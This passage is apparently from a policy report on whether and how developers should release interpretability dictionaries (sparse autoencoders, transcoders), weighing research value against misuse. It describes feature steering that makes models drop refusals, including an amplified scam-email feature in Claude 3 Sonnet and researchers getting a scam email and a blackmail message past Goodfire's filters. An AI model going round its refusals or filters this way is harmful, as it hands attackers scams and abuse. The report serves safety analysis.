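Both companies also withheld details of the closed models when describing their experiments. Gao and colleagues say they used layer 8 of GPT-2, three-quarters of the way through the model, but for GPT-4 they give only the fraction, five-sixths. They also express the compute used to train the GPT-4 dictionaries as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4 itself. Templeton and colleagues likewise give only the relative position of the layer they used in Claude 3 Sonnet. Readers therefore cannot work out how many layers either model has.

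Anthropic took the example texts on its pages from the data used to train the dictionaries. This data resembled part of the model's pretraining data and contained no conversations in the format Anthropic uses to train its assistant. The pages are therefore unlikely to expose what customers typed, but they can still expose personal details. One example for a feature about Los Angeles shows what appears to be a lawyer's telephone number and email address. The passage looks like a public web post, so any harm was probably slight, but more sensitive text could be exposed in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer also shows documents in which a feature was active, but the company's announcement does not name their source.

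Anthropic left out some examples for reasons other than preventing misuse. Templeton and colleagues omitted hateful texts from the main paper because the texts were offensive, and did not link to the examples for a general feature for harm because the content was unpleasant.

Anthropic's own experiments show why it matters that readers cannot steer the model from the feature pages. When the researchers amplified a feature for scam emails, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote one, although it normally refused. This was a single demonstration by people with full access, but the model was in public use and much larger than those in most feature-steering experiments.

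The restriction also prevents independent checking. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of features for deception or dangerous content, since a model can represent lying without lying. They think it is more important to find out when such features become active, which an outsider cannot do with only the pages.

### Options with little or no track record

A developer could let people query a dictionary without letting them download it. A reviewer would submit a text and receive a list of the features active on it, and the developer would limit how many texts each account could submit. Ember comes closest to this, but it also allowed steering, and the models behind it were open. One of Ember's functions, which McGrath and colleagues call AutoSteer, finds features for a behaviour the user describes and sets their strengths automatically, so someone with no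 knowledge of dictionaries could use it.

McGrath reports that Goodfire filtered both what users typed and what the models answered. Korznikov and colleagues still obtained a scam email and a blackmail message through Goodfire's public interface, so whatever filtering applied at the time did not stop them. This is a good reason for a closed-model developer to start with a service that lets users read features but not steer the model.

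A read-only service would let reviewers use their own prompts to compare tests with ordinary use. They could not look for missing features, because that requires the dictionary's tensors and the original activations. The developer could partly compensate by returning the reconstruction error for each token as a single number. An unusually high error would suggest that the dictionary was out of date or poorly suited to the text, but it would not show which concept was missing.

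A publisher could also release a dictionary that is better for reading a model than for steering it. McGrath and colleagues found that relatively narrow dictionaries with few active features steered best, especially in the middle layers. They expected wider dictionaries from early or late layers to classify text better. If the same pattern holds for refusals, a publisher could give reviewers a useful dictionary that would be a poor tool for attackers. No publisher appears to have designed a release this way. Goodfire tested steering with tasks such as talking like a pirate, and the results may not predict how well a dictionary removes refusals.

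A developer could also publish a rotated dictionary, which describes the same features but hides the model's actual coordinates. This would be worthwhile only for a closed model whose interface accepted outside vectors, and no one appears to have publicly released such a dictionary.

Finally, a developer could give the complete dictionary only to vetted reviewers. Goodfire's offer to share its removed features on request is a limited version of this. In a stricter version, reviewers would work on the developer's computers and leave with their results but no files. They could then be given access to activations or even the model's weights, and run checks too risky to allow the public. Everyone else would have to trust reviewers whom the developer had chosen and who might hope to be invited again. An independent body could choose the reviewers instead.

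The table compares these options. Access to the model itself limits how much harm any form of release can prevent, so the harms in the first three rows depend on whether the model is open or closed.

| Form of release | Harm it blocks | Harm it leaves | Checks it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, permissive licence (Gemma Scope 2) | None | Steering wherever users can change activations; partial exposure of a closed model's weights; any private text in the examples | All checks on an open model; on a closed one, only those that need no activations, unless an interface supplies them |
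| Release with a ban on misuse (Qwen-Scope) | Some misuse by people who respect the terms | The same as for a full release, from anyone who ignores the terms | The same as for a full release, with some legal uncertainty for safety testers |
| Filtered release (Goodfire) | Public display of graphic material; steering with the most obvious harmful features | Steering with harmless-looking features; partial exposure of a closed model's weights | Most checks, but poor coverage of the removed subjects |
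| Feature pages only (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4) | Steering with the published features; nearly all exposure of weights | Private text in the examples | Reading labels and examples, with almost no way to test a claim about behaviour |
| Read-only queries with limits | Steering; most exposure of weights | Leaks of the prompts or results that the service stores | Tests on the reviewer's own prompts, but no search for missing features |
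| Rotated dictionary | Direct use of its directions in the developer's interface | Exposure through shapes, angles and transcoders | Nearly all checks, if the interface rotates the activations it returns in the same way |
| Vetted reviewers only | All three feared harms, as long as nothing leaks | The effects of a full release if one copy leaks | The most thorough checks, but only for a few people |

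A developer can combine these forms. For a closed model, it could publish feature pages with screened examples, offer read-only queries to registered users, and let a few reviewers examine the complete dictionary under supervision. This would expose much less than a full release but still let outsiders check whether the public pages accurately represent the dictionary.

### The case for open release

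McGrath and colleagues make the most explicit argument that publishing dictionaries is safe. They do not believe that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affects risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that". A better way to stop a model from refusing would not create a biological weapons risk if the model could give little help even without refusals.

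This argument covers only harms that require a capable model. Llama 3.3 70B can write scam emails or abuse, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge a spectrum of harm. They offer the claim about capability as a judgement and report no experiment to support it.

In one demonstration, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about the Andromeda galaxy while being steered to talk like a pirate. Moderate steering changed the style completely and left most of the facts correct. Stronger steering introduced more errors, until every factual claim in the answer was false, but the language model grading the answers still gave high scores. Strong steering could therefore leave an attacker with useless instructions, while moderate steering might still produce usable ones.

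The marginal-risk argument is stronger because it holds however capable the open model is. A dictionary adds to the danger only if it improves on existing ways of removing refusals.

Another argument for publishing dictionaries is that it saves some researchers far more compute than it saves a determined attacker. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the first Gemma Scope used about 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B and produced more than 400 dictionaries. Each dictionary took, on average, less than 0.04% of the compute used to train the model, although wider ones took more than narrow ones. An attacker may need only one dictionary and could train it without a public release. A researcher who wants to follow a behaviour through every layer of a model needs a whole set, which few academic groups have the compute to train.

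Templeton and colleagues' results complicate this argument. They point out that a dictionary has to be trained only once, after which a user can find a relevant feature with one or a few prompts. When they used the same few examples to compute steering directions without a dictionary, most of those directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the features had worked. A dictionary might therefore help an attacker who wants an unusual behaviour and has few examples of it.

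This advantage probably matters little for refusals, since public test sets already contain hundreds of harmful requests that can be used to compute a refusal direction. Templeton and colleagues were also unsure whether it would matter in practice, and did not conclude that methods without a dictionary were generally worse.

Open release can also help developers improve safety training. *Qwen-Scope* used a dictionary to find safety-related features that an existing set of training examples rarely activated, then had a language model write examples meant to activate them. The table shows the results of fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions plus different sets of safety examples. The overall score gives equal weight to resisting harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

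| Safety examples added | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without feature guidance | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic chosen by feature | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The model scored almost as well with the feature-guided examples as with 15 times as many ordinary ones. The whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, and the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose slightly. The result supports using dictionaries to make safety training less clumsy, but it does not show that they make a model harder to misuse.

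### Goodfire's argument and the models of 2026

Goodfire's December 2024 claim about capability concerned the leading open models of that time. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable, so a publisher can no longer assume that a model would be of little use to someone planning serious harm. McGrath and colleagues expected to have to revise their judgement. They committed Goodfire to tracking these risks and developing safety evaluations as the basis for a Responsible Scaling Plan, a policy that ties precautions to capabilities.

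If a new open model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, Goodfire's reason for publishing a dictionary would no longer apply, but the marginal-risk argument still might. Most of the danger would come from releasing the model itself, and withholding the dictionary would do little to reduce it.

A dictionary might remove refusals with less damage to the model than other methods do, but this has not been tested. The difference would matter more for a capable model, because a small error can ruin a difficult procedure, so even a small gain in accuracy can make the model's instructions usable. The publisher of a very capable open model should therefore compare the methods on that model before relying on results from small ones.

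Goodfire's claim does not cover closed models and should not be extended to them. An outsider cannot ablate a direction inside a closed model, or fine-tune it without the developer's cooperation, so the developer's safeguards are real obstacles. How much a dictionary adds to the risk of steering depends on the interface, however capable the model is. A developer whose interface accepts arbitrary vectors should restrict that access first.

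A more capable closed model also has more valuable weights. A transcoder that approximates part of a leading model could help a well-funded competitor or a hostile state, while one for an old model might interest only a few researchers. No known method turns transcoders into a working copy of the model, but developers of the most capable closed models still have a stronger reason to withhold transcoders than to withhold feature labels.

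### The case for restriction

A publisher cannot recall a dictionary, so deleting the original files would have little effect if someone discovered a serious attack. CC-BY-4.0 does not allow a licensor to withdraw permission from people who follow its terms, and even when a licence ends automatically, users still have the files. Copies also spread beyond the publisher's control. Qwen distributed its dictionaries through Hugging Face and ModelScope, and a copy of one *Qwen-Scope* model card also appears on a third hosting site, GitCode.

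A release that seems safe today may become less safe as methods improve. The weights hidden by TaylorMLP looked secure until researchers found a way to reconstruct them. The risk can also fall over time, because an old model's secrets lose value as better models replace it. It may fall less if a developer builds new products on an old base model, since the old dictionary may still describe them.

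A developer cannot undo a wide release, so when there is little evidence about the risks, it has good reason to start with a limited one and expand it if tests find no problem. This argument is weak for open models, because the alternatives to a dictionary are already public. It is much stronger for closed models, because nobody has tested the main attacks on weights or private text.

Some publishers have expressed caution. The Qwen team concedes that safeguards are insufficient, and Anthropic cites safety as one reason for keeping details of Claude 3 Sonnet private. Neither describes a specific attack that a dictionary would make possible. Their caution shows that people who build these tools take misuse seriously, but it does not help estimate the size of the risk.

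Marginal-risk reasoning can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each publisher compares its release with what is already available, including what earlier publishers released on the same reasoning. A labelled dictionary adds little risk to an unlabelled one, a hosted steering tool adds little to the labels, and an automatic feature finder adds little to the tool. Together, they can let a beginner do what previously required a specialist. To avoid this, a publisher could judge its own addition and also compare the whole set of available tools with the model's weights alone.

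Withholding a dictionary prevents outsiders from using it to find faults in the model, and it may also benefit the developer commercially. When a company cites both safety and competition as reasons, as Anthropic did, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Developers could make their decisions easier to judge by giving the reason for each item they withhold and naming the attack they hope to prevent.

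### Recorded misuse

The publishers' documents discussed above record no misuse of a dictionary. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because most of the documents date from the time of release, before anyone outside could have misused the files. The closest documented case is a test in which Korznikov and colleagues obtained harmful answers from Goodfire's service to expose the problem.

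Misuse of a downloaded dictionary would be hard to detect. A person could run the model and the dictionary on a private computer, and a scam email written this way would look like one from a fine-tuned or jailbroken model. Download counts would not show what people did with the files.

Hosted services are better placed to collect evidence. A company such as Goodfire could publish how many harmful requests its filters blocked, how many of those involved steering, and whether the users had chosen features with harmful or harmless labels. Those figures would help other publishers decide whether to filter features or focus on screening the model's answers.
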